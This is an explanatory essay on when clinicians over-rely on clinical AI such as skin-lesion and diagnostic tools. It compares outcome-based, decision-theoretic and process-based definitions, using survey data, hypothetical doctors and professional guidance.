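# Over-reliance on clinical AI: what it is, and when passing on a system's advice is a fault

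## What clinical AI advises and how clinicians use it

Clinical AI systems use machine learning to diagnose patients, estimate their risks or recommend treatment. Over-reliance on such a system means relying on it more than one should. Writers on medical AI often warn against it, but they disagree about what makes reliance excessive. Some look at whether the advice was wrong, and others at whether the clinician formed her own judgement. A third group holds that following a well-tested system can be right even when the clinician disagrees with it.

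The dispute is sharpest over uncritical relay, which means passing a system's output to a patient or colleague without independent assessment. An independent assessment is a judgement that the clinician forms from the patient's evidence and that could have contradicted the system's output.

### Three kinds of system

Some devices return a finished result. One is DERM, a skin cancer tool made by the London company Skin Analytics. After a GP refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, staff photograph it through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone and upload the picture. The algorithm assigns one of seven labels, from melanoma down to benign, and picks the more severe label when a lesion has features of two. According to *The technologies*, by NICE, the body that assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, if the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway and receives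 the result with advice on what to watch for. If the label is cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case.

DERM can run alone or with a "second read" by a healthcare professional, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. When it runs alone, it is an autonomous device, meaning it has authority to give a result that no clinician has to interpret or confirm. In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced DERM's rollout to all 18 trusts in South East England, when 25 NHS trusts already used it (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*).

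Other tools score or flag a case and leave the clinician to decide what that means for the patient. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, cites software that flags possible lung cancer on a chest X-ray or marks a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two tools that look at the same mole can differ in this way. NICE left Moleanalyzer pro out of its assessment of DERM because Moleanalyzer pro's makers designed it to inform a decision about whether to take a biopsy, while DERM's job is to sort referrals.

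Language models produce a written case for a diagnosis. Researchers at Harvard Medical School are developing one for teaching, called Dr. CaBot, which works through a difficult case as an expert would in front of colleagues, listing the possibilities and reasoning to an answer. The commercial products are mostly chatbots that answer a doctor's questions at the bedside. They include OpenEvidence, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, and a new version of the reference work UpToDate. The Miami Herald describes them as a second wave of medical AI, after the software that writes up patient visits.

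Unlike a label alone, written reasons give a clinician something to check, but they can also persuade. A trainee GP in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) said that the answers are so elaborate that one tends to rely on them. A clinician who has only checked that the argument is coherent has not yet made an independent assessment, which has to start from the patient.

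Clinics may not use a tool the way its vendor describes it. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) separate decision support from what they call decision substitution, where the tool in effect makes the decision and the clinician's expertise plays no part. They count a tool as a substitute, even if the vendor sells it as support, when no clinician could assess the factors behind its recommendation in a reasonable clinical time. That test looks too strict, because a doctor who cannot trace how an algorithm arrived at "sepsis" can still examine the patient for sepsis. But they are surely right that busy clinicians will feel tempted to treat a flag as a final decision.

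### How widely clinicians use them

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that 72% use at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Another 9% were unsure which applications their practice offers. The survey's headline figure of 81% combines these two groups, but an article by O'Reilly (2026) for the AMA's own news service, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, treats it as the share of doctors using AI.

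Much of this use is reading and paperwork. Doctors most commonly used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%), and 30% used it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The 17% figure probably understates how many take clinical advice from AI, since a doctor who looks up the standard of care for a patient is also getting treatment advice.

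A study published in JAMA in October 2026 covered 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the platform grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians in the study sent it 270 million queries. Clinical decisions, particularly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. If the diagnosis share holds for all 270 million, that is about 37 million diagnostic questions. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they have the least knowledge to check an answer against.

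More than half of US physicians now use AI daily, according to a November 2026 survey reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026). The survey came from Doximity, a professional network that sells AI tools to doctors and so has an interest in a high number, but the OpenEvidence logs make the figure plausible.

The best figures on tools that score and flag cover hospitals and are older. ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. They used it most often to predict how inpatients would fare.

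None of this shows how often clinicians pass on an answer unchecked. The AMA asked which applications doctors use, and OpenEvidence's logs record nothing after the query. The German interviews by Dreher and colleagues come closer to showing it, but they covered only 17 trainee GPs. Fifteen of the 17 used AI at least several times a week, typically through free apps on their own devices, and most often to list possible diagnoses. Fourteen said that the decision stays with the doctor. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. Three nonetheless recalled a case in which an output had, or might have, strongly swayed them. Several thought GPs were especially exposed because they work alone, with no senior colleague nearby to ask.

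Clinicians' own reports of whether AI advice influenced them may be unreliable. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which AI advice misled clinicians who later denied being misled.

### Reliance, trust, automation bias and complacency

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. Trust is confidence that the system will get things right. People usually rely on the systems they trust, but not always. A junior doctor may think the ward's sepsis alert is useless but still start antibiotics in response to it because the protocol requires it. She relies on the alert without trusting it. Her consultant may think highly of the alert but never open it, and so not rely on it at all. A survey of doctors' confidence in AI is therefore weak evidence about over-reliance.

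Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of seeking and weighing other information. For example, a GP who sees "benign" on the screen might not ask whether the mole has changed lately, though she would have asked without the tool. *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance from Health Education England, which then trained NHS staff, links automation bias to time pressure and to a clinician's lack of confidence in the task. Experimenters have found it in clinicians at every level of expertise.

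AHRQ defines complacency as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. For example, a radiologist might study every flagged scan carefully but fail to notice that the tool has flagged half as many scans since a software update. She would be complacent because she failed to monitor the tool over time, even though she showed no automation bias on any scan she read.

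Automation bias and complacency can be hard to tell apart in practice. Health Education England warns that staff under pressure may come to read a missing flag as a sign of low risk. This is probably partly automation bias, because staff rely on the missing flag instead of looking properly, and partly complacency, because nobody is checking what the tool misses.

Published definitions of automation bias also differ. AHRQ calls it a tendency to "over-rely on automation", which assumes that the reliance is excessive. Janhonen and colleagues describe it as a behaviour in which the clinician defers to the system instead of investigating and judging for herself. The behavioural definition is more useful because it leaves open whether accepting advice without searching further is sometimes sensible.

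Clinicians can also under-rely on a system, which means relying on it less than they should, for example by rejecting correct advice. Health Education England names two tendencies that lead to under-reliance: aversion bias, which is scepticism towards AI despite strong evidence that it performs well, and rejection bias, which is dismissing a recommendation without due thought because it contradicts one's intuition.

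### Four clinicians

In a hypothetical case, a patient has a dark mole on the forearm. The clinic photographs it, and an AI tool returns the output "benign". Four clinicians each see the same patient, photograph and output.

- Dr Adams tells the patient that the mole is benign without looking at it. He has no particular reason to think the tool good enough to work unchecked.
- Dr Baker examines the mole before she reads the output. She judges it benign, sees that the tool agrees, and tells the patient so.
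- Dr Chen examines the mole and suspects cancer. She knows that the tool's accuracy in testing is higher than her own, so she sets her view aside and tells the patient that the mole is benign.
- Dr Diaz does not look either. His clinic has validated the tool for exactly this use, meaning that it has tested whether "benign" results can safely go out without a clinician's review, and he knows this.

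Each of the four cases has two versions, one where the output is right and the mole is harmless, and one where the output is wrong and the mole is an early melanoma. The patient hears the same thing in all eight versions, and goes home with an untreated cancer in the four where the output is wrong.

Dr Adams and Dr Diaz both relay the output uncritically, in the sense defined above, so an observer could not tell them apart. The difference is that other people validated Dr Diaz's system beforehand, and he knows it. Some NHS clinicians are in a similar position to Dr Diaz. NHS England advises clinics to consider starting DERM with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how it runs locally. But for patients with black or brown skin, who make up fewer of the cases so far, NHS England wants the second read to continue throughout a three-year period of evidence gathering.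 So whether Dr Diaz is still within "exactly this use" can depend on the patient.

Dr Baker's examination counts as an independent assessment because it could have gone against the tool. It helps that she examined the patient before seeing the tool's answer. Health Education England reports that automation bias is more likely when the AI's answer comes early, since people may stop looking for contrary evidence once they have a plausible result. If she had read "benign" first, her agreement would be weaker evidence. In the version of the case where the tool is wrong, she also misses the melanoma, and her patient is no better off than Dr Adams's.

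Dr Chen shows deference, which means adopting the system's verdict because of its standing as a source, even against one's own view. Automation bias doesn't describe her well, because she looked for other evidence and weighed it before giving more weight to the tool's record. Her deference spares the patient a needless biopsy in the version where the tool is right, but leads her to give up the correct answer in the version where it is wrong. A real Dr Chen could ask a colleague or refer the patient on, but the case leaves those options out so that she must either follow the tool or override it, which means rejecting its output and acting on a different judgement.

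### Over-reliance, blame and a general rule

People who argue about cases like these often treat three questions as one, including whether the clinician over-relied. Judging over-reliance by results will give different verdicts on the two versions of each case, while judging it only by conduct must give the same verdict, since the clinician did the same thing in both.

Culpability, which means deserving moral blame for an act or omission, is separate from over-reliance, and either can occur without the other. Suppose Dr Adams is a trainee in his first week, and his supervisor has told him that results go straight to patients. He may well have over-relied, but much of the blame would seem to belong to the supervisor. Or suppose Dr Diaz had never heard of the validation and skipped the examination because he was bored. The tool was still fit to run alone, so perhaps he relied on it no more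 than he should have, but his indifference to the patient looks like a fault. Legal liability is a further question. When the AMA asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, they put clear liability frameworks first on average.

The remaining question is whether anyone can state a general rule in advance that would sort all eight cases correctly and still work for the next tool. "Always look first" does not distinguish Dr Diaz from Dr Adams, and it would rule out autonomous devices altogether. "Follow whichever is more accurate, the clinician or the tool" is incomplete unless it specifies whether accuracy is measured on all skin lesions or on lesions like this one in patients like this one. "Pass on only correct results" would protect every patient if clinicians could follow it, but none of the four clinicians knows which version of the case they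 are in.

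## The view that over-reliance means accepting wrong advice

Most experimenters who study how people use AI advice hold that a user over-relies when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies when she rejects correct advice. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, present this as the typical definition. They add a clause about delegating a decision when one should not, as do Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. But that clause assumes an answer to the question in dispute, and the standard measures omit the clause.

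Warren and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The doctor both accepts a wrong diagnosis and fails to check it, but under the definition only accepting the wrong diagnosis makes this over-reliance. A doctor who checked carefully and still accepted it would also be over-relying, while a doctor who accepted a correct diagnosis without checking would not.

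### How experimenters measure it

The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that users accept. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that it mixes people whom the advice misled with people who would have made the same mistake alone. To separate the two groups, they took a design from research on human advisers in which participants answer alone, see the advice, then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a sequence like this in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

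Since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight combinations. In four of them the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these, because if a participant says "benign", the tool's output is "benign" and she says "benign" again, nobody can tell whether she relied on the tool or on herself. That leaves four outcomes:

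| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They calculate two rates from these outcomes. Among cases where the participant was wrong at first and the advice was right, the adoption rate, which they call "relative AI reliance", is the share in which she switched to the advice. Among cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong, the resistance rate, or "relative self-reliance", is the share in which she kept her answer. Someone who scores 1 on both accepts every good correction and refuses every bad one. A resistance rate of 0.6 means that she gave up a correct answer in 40% of the cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

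The measure works for any question with a known answer, including medical ones. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, gave 46 lay people a tool to tell apart the common cold, influenza and dengue. When the researchers trained the tool on data with too many dengue cases, users had more trouble matching their reliance to its performance.

### What speaks for it

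On this view, an experimenter can observe over-reliance directly, without asking people whether the advice influenced them. This is an advantage if clinicians are as bad at noticing AI influence as the experiment described by Janhonen and colleagues suggests.

Anyone can also count over-reliance defined this way, and keeping separate rates for right and wrong advice shows things that a single score would hide. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants relied on advice appropriately more often when it came with a written explanation, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably improve error detection. Participants accepted most of the wrong advice either way, overriding it in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

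The best argument for the definition is its link to harm. Schemmer and colleagues imagine a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer alone but misses it because the AI's advice was wrong. In every case of over-reliance in their table, the patient would have received the right answer if the clinician had not followed the system. They think it makes a major ethical difference whether the advice caused the error or the clinician would have made it anyway, and this seems right. A definition based only on whether clinicians had checked the advice would also include many lapses that hurt nobody.

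### A thousand cases

The definition runs into trouble when the system is much better than the clinician. Suppose that 1,000 patients each need a yes/no answer, such as whether a mole is cancerous. The clinician alone is right in 80% of cases and the system in 95%. Their errors are independent, which means that the system is no more likely to be wrong where she is wrong than anywhere else. Both are then right in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of cases, and the other shares follow in the same way:

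| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 760 | 40 |
| Clinician wrong | 190 | 10 |

Now suppose she always passes on the system's answer, whatever her own first answer was. She adopts the system's advice in all 190 cases where she began wrong and it was right, so her adoption rate is 1. She also adopts it in all 40 cases where she began right and it was wrong, so her resistance rate is 0, the worst possible score. Yet she is right in 950 cases, compared with 800 if she had worked alone.

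She could raise her resistance rate to 0.5 by sticking to her own answer in half of all disagreements, chosen at random. She would then correct 20 of the system's mistakes but overrule it in 95 cases where it was right, and her total would fall to 875. To do better than plain relaying, she has to correct more errors than she introduces. If she catches 20 of the 40 errors, for instance, she must reject fewer than 20 of the 190 correct outputs, or about one in ten. Whether clinicians can do this is an empirical question ("Does a clinician's check improve on the system's advice?").

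Schemmer and colleagues accept that if a system's errors are random and nobody can detect them, the user should always follow either the system or their own judgment, whichever performs better on average. They therefore confine their measure to tasks where many of the errors are systematic, so that an attentive user could learn to spot them. This restriction is reasonable, but a hospital manager who reads a resistance rate of 0 in a report cannot tell which kind of task produced it.

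The way researchers choose their cases can also make relaying look worse than it is. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a system that was 86% accurate. The researchers picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, and did not tell participants how accurate the system was. This was a sensible way to collect enough errors to study, but it meant that anyone who always followed the advice would have got only half of the answers right, compared with 86% on an ordinary batch of reviews.

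### Judging by luck

A more general complaint is that the definition makes over-reliance depend on luck. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was bad. They also imagine two loan applications with the same details, on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the definition, a lender who followed the advice both times relied appropriately once and over-relied once, though she could not tell the applications apart.

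Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use an umbrella to make the same point. Someone who takes one because rain is forecast has not made a mistake just because it stays dry. They argue that experimenters should score a decision against the information the person had, and that few experiments make this possible. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best decision. In the other 29, participants who seemed to show bad judgement may have guessed reasonably about a task that was badly explained.

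A defender can reply that a single case shows little and that luck evens out over many. This works for comparing two clinicians who see the same large batch of patients. It doesn't help the relayer in the 1,000 cases, whose resistance rate would still be 0 after a million. The rate covers only cases where the system was wrong, and anyone who consistently follows a good system will score badly on a sample of its failures.

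A perfect score doesn't guarantee good results either. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI sorts images and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let users see at once when it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake is 50% accurate alone, and both follow the AI only when it is right. Their reliance is almost perfect, but Avery ends up right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

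Fok and Weld instead call reliance appropriate when the user accepts advice from a system she can expect to outperform her. This fixes the loan case, because the two applications now get the same verdict.

### Comparing the clinician with a rational user

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measure. They begin from a contradiction in published results. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow its advice too rarely. Yet researchers who count outcomes in the usual way find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too often.

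The remedy is to compare the real user with an imaginary rational one. The rational user sees the case, the real user's first answer and the system's answer, and knows how often each source is right in cases that look like this one. When the answers differ, the rational user picks the one with the better expected result. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which that person follows the system. A person over-relies if this level is higher than the rational user's, and under-relies if it is lower.

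A person can fall short of the rational user by following the system too often or too rarely, or by following it at the right rate but on the wrong cases. To separate these faults, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible for someone who follows the system as often as the real user does. If the rational user's score is R, this restricted score is Rm, and the real user's score is B, then R − Rm is the loss from relying at the wrong rate ("reliance loss"), and Rm − B is the loss from poor error detection ("discrimination loss"). Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between R and the score from always following the better source.

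In the 1,000 cases, the clinician and the system disagree 230 times, and the system is right in 190 of these, or 83%. If nothing about the patients helps to tell which 190, the rational user follows the system every time and scores 950. The relayer does exactly the same. Neither kind of loss arises, and she has not over-relied, even though her resistance rate is 0. (Strictly, the divided versions of the losses are undefined here, because the rational user gains nothing over always following the system, and one cannot divide by zero.)

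The relayer avoids over-relying only if nothing about the patients helps her tell when the tool is wrong. Suppose instead that the tool does badly on moles partly covered by hair, which anyone can see, and that 40 of the 230 disagreements involve such moles, with the clinician right in 30 of those 40. The rational user now overrides the tool on hairy moles, follows it on the others, and is right in 970 cases. The relayer is still right in 950. She follows the tool in every disagreement, while the rational user follows it in 83% of them, so she over-relies, and all 20 cases she loses are reliance loss. A colleague who also follows the tool in 83% of disagreements, but picks her 40 overrides at random, relies on it exactly as much as she should. She is right in only about 924 cases on average, and her whole loss comes from poor error detection.

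In a later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much one source could add to another by subtracting the rational user's score with the second source alone from her score with both. In the original 1,000 cases, the clinician is right 40 times when the system is wrong, but her judgement adds nothing to the system's because nobody can pick out those 40. With the hairy moles, her judgement and the sight of the mole together add 20 correct answers. Guo, Wu and colleagues note that a physician may know things that the patient's structured records leave out, and wherever that knowledge bears on the diagnosis, always relaying the system's advice wastes it.

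The distinction also matters in real data. Guo and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The participants followed the AI more than a rational user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed that. In an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, much as in the example of the 1,000 cases, participants in every condition would have done better by always following the AI, and even the rational user could barely improve on that policy.

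### The four clinicians

On the plain definition, all four clinicians over-relied if the mole is a melanoma, because they accepted wrong advice, and none of them did if it is harmless. Either way, Dr Adams gets the same verdict as Dr Diaz, whose clinic had validated the tool.

The version with first answers gives a stranger result, because the only clinician it can count as over-reliant is Dr Chen, who examined the patient and weighed what she saw against the tool's record. She over-relied if the mole is a melanoma and relied correctly if it is harmless. Dr Baker's case is excluded because her first answer agreed with the tool, and Dr Adams and Dr Diaz can't be scored because they never formed a first answer.

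On the rational-user account, whether a clinician over-relies doesn't depend on what the mole turns out to be. Dr Baker still has no reliance level, since she and the tool agreed. For Dr Chen, the answer depends on how often the tool is right when it gives "benign" and a clinician like her suspects cancer, which may be very different from its average accuracy. It also depends on the stakes, because Guo and colleagues allow some errors to count as worse than others. Suppose the tool is right in 190 of every 230 such disagreements. A rational user would still override it if missing a melanoma is more than 4.75 times as bad as a needless biopsy (190 divided by 40), and most people would surely say it is. On those numbers, Dr Chen over-relies if she habitually defers, even though the tool is more accurate than she is.

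The account does not easily fit Dr Adams and Dr Diaz. Guo and colleagues assume that the user makes her own prediction as well as consulting the advice, and they warn that their measure becomes inaccurate if she anchors on the AI. Even if we extended the measure by asking what each man would have said if he had looked at the mole, their scores would be identical, because they follow the same tool in the same way. To distinguish them, we have to add Hullman and colleagues' requirement and judge each man against the information he had. Dr Diaz knew about the validation. A rational person who knew as little about the tool as Dr Adams did would probably have looked at the mole.

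Even then, Dr Diaz may be at fault for not looking at the mole. Despite the validation, a quick look might catch some of the melanomas that the tool misses. If it would, he does worse than the rational user in Guo and colleagues' measure, who sees the mole without spending any time on it. Whether he should have looked then depends on what else he could have done with the time, which the measure leaves out.

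### Cases where the clinician and the system agree

Leaving out the cases where the clinician and the system agree removes most of the data. They agree in 770 of the 1,000 cases, and would agree in 905 if both were 95% accurate. As both become more accurate, the measure covers a smaller share of patients.

Both rates leave out some patients who come to harm. In 10 of the 1,000 cases, the clinician and the tool are both wrong, so the patient gets a wrong answer. Reliance may have contributed to some of these errors. A clinician who leans towards "benign" but has a slight doubt might have looked again if the tool had not agreed with her. Raees and Papangelis note that studies using the older, simpler count treat such cases as over-reliance, but that count also includes mistakes that would have happened without the advice.

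Schemmer and colleagues answer that nobody can observe reliance in these cases, so it is better not to claim to. That is fair for an individual, but researchers can get around the problem for a group by comparing people who receive advice with people who do not. About five of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measure the AI's effect on accuracy this way. The comparison would show whether agreement with the tool leads to more missed melanomas overall, though not which clinicians relied on it.

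A harder problem is that asking for a first answer changes how people behave. Someone who would relay the output uncritically in a clinic has to give her own answer first in the experiment, so the design removes the behaviour being studied. Guo and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which some participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw it with the question. Those who answered first came closer to the rational reliance level, though they were slightly worse at telling which advice to accept. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore understate over-reliance in clinics where people see the output from the start.

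### When nobody knows the right answer

Experimenters can score answers because they choose questions whose answers they know. In a clinic, a patient whose melanoma is wrongly labelled "benign" goes home without a biopsy, and nobody learns of the error unless the melanoma grows and she comes back. Ibrahim and colleagues count medicine among the fields where one can check outcomes, but this is easier for a mole under a microscope than for a choice between two reasonable treatments. They also point out that a language model's answer can be partly right, which scoring answers as simply right or wrong cannot capture.

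A defender of this view can say that a definition may be correct even if nobody can apply it at the bedside. An auditor who follows up patients a year later could use it to find where a tool is misleading people. That seems a good use for the definition, though it gives Dr Adams no guidance at the time.

The rational-user account does better here because it depends only on the odds at the time, but those odds have to be estimated. Fok and Weld ask what information the estimate should rest on, and list several candidates. One is the system's overall record, another adds the details of the case, and a third adds the system's particular answer. The answer can matter because a tool such as DERM favours the more severe label in uncertain cases, so a "benign" may deserve more confidence than the tool's average accuracy suggests. Each choice of information gives the rational user a different expectation,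 and could lead to a different verdict on the same clinician.

Guo and colleagues (2024) estimate the odds from experiments in which the right answers are known. When every case is different, as with free text, they can only put upper and lower bounds on the rational user's score. They get the upper bound by treating every case as unique and the lower bound by grouping similar cases. A clinic has less evidence than these experiments provide, especially about kinds of patients who are rare in the tool's data. NHS England is still gathering evidence on DERM for patients with black or brown skin, so it may not yet be possible to say with much precision how far a rational clinician would rely on it for them.

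## The view that over-reliance means skipping one's own assessment

On the process view, a clinician over-relies on a system if she passes on its output without independently assessing the patient, even when the output is right. She can know whether she made that assessment without knowing the right answer or how likely the system is to give it.

This view avoids the problems that counting outcomes has with luck and with cases where the clinician and the system agree. It also gives the clinician a rule she can follow with the patient in front of her. On this view, Dr Adams over-relied whatever the mole turns out to be, and Dr Baker did not, even if both of them sent home a patient with melanoma. But Dr Diaz also over-relied by this standard, even though his clinic had validated the tool for use without review.

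### From a description to a rule

The view grew out of human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996, and in 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both automation bias and complacency to where people direct their attention. An operator with several tasks tends to stop watching the one the machine usually handles well. Janhonen and colleagues, who draw on this research, describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and think experts are no less prone to it than amateurs.

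Learned carelessness is a good reason to object to relaying results unchecked, even when they are right. Suppose Dr Adams relays 200 "benign" results without looking at the moles, and all of them are correct. Nothing has given him a reason to look, and looking seems more of a waste each time. If the system also calls the 201st mole benign and it is a melanoma, he will relay that result too. He did the same thing all 201 times, although judging by outcomes gives 200 good decisions and one bad one. A supervisor who wanted to prevent the last would have had to object to the earlier ones.

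Human-factors researchers mostly described how people behave, and bioethicists have turned that description into a rule. Janhonen and colleagues oppose decision substitution, where the tool in effect decides, but they don't want clinicians to check everything. They think it sensible to trust, with minimal suspicion, a spreadsheet that has worked for years, and they want doctors to save their effort for the parts of the job that need it.

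One of their reasons is that the system may lack information that a clinician could get. In their example, an algorithm approves discharge with physiotherapy at home for a patient who cannot walk on level ground. The decision may be valid on everything in the medical record, but the patient lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more up to the bedroom, and someone has to ask about the home to find that out. They also say that a clinician who adopts a diagnosis without thinking about it may be unable to explain it to the patient, and that when staff use a "support" tool as a substitute, nobody can say who is responsible for the decision. The first reason is much stronger for discharge planning than for reading a photograph of a mole, where the tool already has most of what a doctor would look at.

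### What professional bodies ask for

The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) has the strictest wording. Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they shape a patient's care. Read literally, this rules out autonomous devices, but the statement's preamble accepts that AI may work independently in specific, well-defined tasks as long as humans remain accountable. These requirements differ, because the head of a service can be accountable for its results without reviewing each one.

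The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* sets out a policy, adopted in November 2024, that calls for a "qualified human" to step in at specified points whenever AI influences a clinical decision. A qualified human is a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The greater the potential harm, the earlier the physician should step in. In 2026, AMA delegates added that autonomous and semi-autonomous tools should work at the direction of the treating physician (Henry 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

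The definition of a qualified human is demanding. A GP who cannot reliably recognise a melanoma without help would not qualify to check a skin cancer tool, though GPs have more to gain from such a tool than dermatologists do. Many of the clinicians who ask OpenEvidence about fields outside their own specialty would not qualify either. The definition makes some sense, because someone who could not do the task alone will struggle to spot a wrong answer, but it would limit AI to helping doctors with work they can already do.

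The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, published an ethics paper in September 2026. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the ACP wants AI to promote physicians' independent judgement, not replace it. It would allow autonomous AI only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and only if a clinician can be brought in. Clearing a suspected melanoma is probably not a low-risk decision.

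Regulators ask for less. In the UK, the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* tells doctors that they are responsible for decisions they take when using AI and should apply their professional judgement to it "as with other medical devices". The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* asks doctors to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. Neither tells doctors to check every output, and Dr Diaz could plausibly say that he had met both standards. The professional bodies therefore agree that doctors remain responsible, but only the WMA's definition amounts to the full process view, and even the WMA makes an exception to it.

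### How much counts as an assessment

Words such as "review" and "oversight" leave open what the clinician has to do. The bioethics article *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* makes this complaint about regulation in general, which often assumes that adding a human to a machine will produce the best of both. For the mole, the possibilities run from almost nothing to a full examination:

| What the clinician does | What she could catch |
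|---|---|
| Reads the output and passes it on | Nothing |
| Checks the patient's name and the quality of the photograph | A mix-up or an unusable picture |
| Asks whether the tool suits this patient | Use on patients it was not tested for |
| Reads the system's reasons and looks for gaps | A bad argument or a missed alternative |
| Examines the patient, knowing the output | A wrong output, unless it has coloured what she sees |
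| Examines the patient and reaches a view before seeing the output | A wrong output |

A clinician can check the photograph and the tool's suitability without forming an opinion about the mole. Those checks are still worth doing. The ACP wants physicians to be ready to explain whether a system applies to a particular patient, much as they already do with trial findings.

Reading the system's reasons does not by itself count as making one's own assessment, but it can lead to one. Suppose a language model's argument that a mole is benign assumes that the mole has not changed. A clinician who asks the patient whether it has changed is checking the argument against the patient's history.

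As this example suggests, an assessment doesn't have to take long. A photograph doesn't show that a mole has doubled in size since the spring, but the patient may know. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* proposes that clinicians treat patients as partners in interpreting a system's output, and asking the patient one question might tell the clinician more than a minute spent looking at the mole through a magnifying lens.

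Forming a view before seeing the tool's output, as Dr Baker did, takes the most time. A clinic that required this for every patient would save little work by using the tool, though it might still gain accuracy.

### When an endorsement adds no evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) devised a test that makes the idea of independence more exact when he asked how a layperson should weigh agreement among experts. He argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

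Let H be the claim that the mole is harmless. X(H) means that the tool endorses H, and Y(H) means that the clinician does. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if H is true than if H is false. For the tool alone, that ratio is:

P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not-H)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the clinician endorses the claim as well, the ratio becomes:

[P(X(H) | H) × P(Y(H) | X(H) and H)] ÷ [P(X(H) | not-H) × P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H)]

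The new terms are the chance that she agrees with the tool when it is right and the chance that she agrees when it is wrong. If these are equal, they cancel, which leaves the ratio for the tool alone. Goldman calls someone for whom they are equal a "non-discriminating reflector". Even if she agreed in only 80% of cases, or 40%, her agreement would add nothing if it were just as likely when the tool was wrong as when it was right.

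Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 referred moles is a melanoma, so the odds that a mole is harmless are 49 to 1. The tool returns "benign" for 90% of harmless moles and 5% of melanomas, so a "benign" result multiplies the odds by 18, to 882 to 1. Dr Adams passes on the result whether it is right or wrong, so his opinion leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose that, among the moles the tool has passed, Dr Baker would independently judge 90% of the harmless ones and 30% of the melanomas benign. Her agreement multiplies the odds by 3, to 2,646 to 1. Although she misses nearly a third of these melanomas, her agreement still cuts the patient's remaining risk by about two-thirds.

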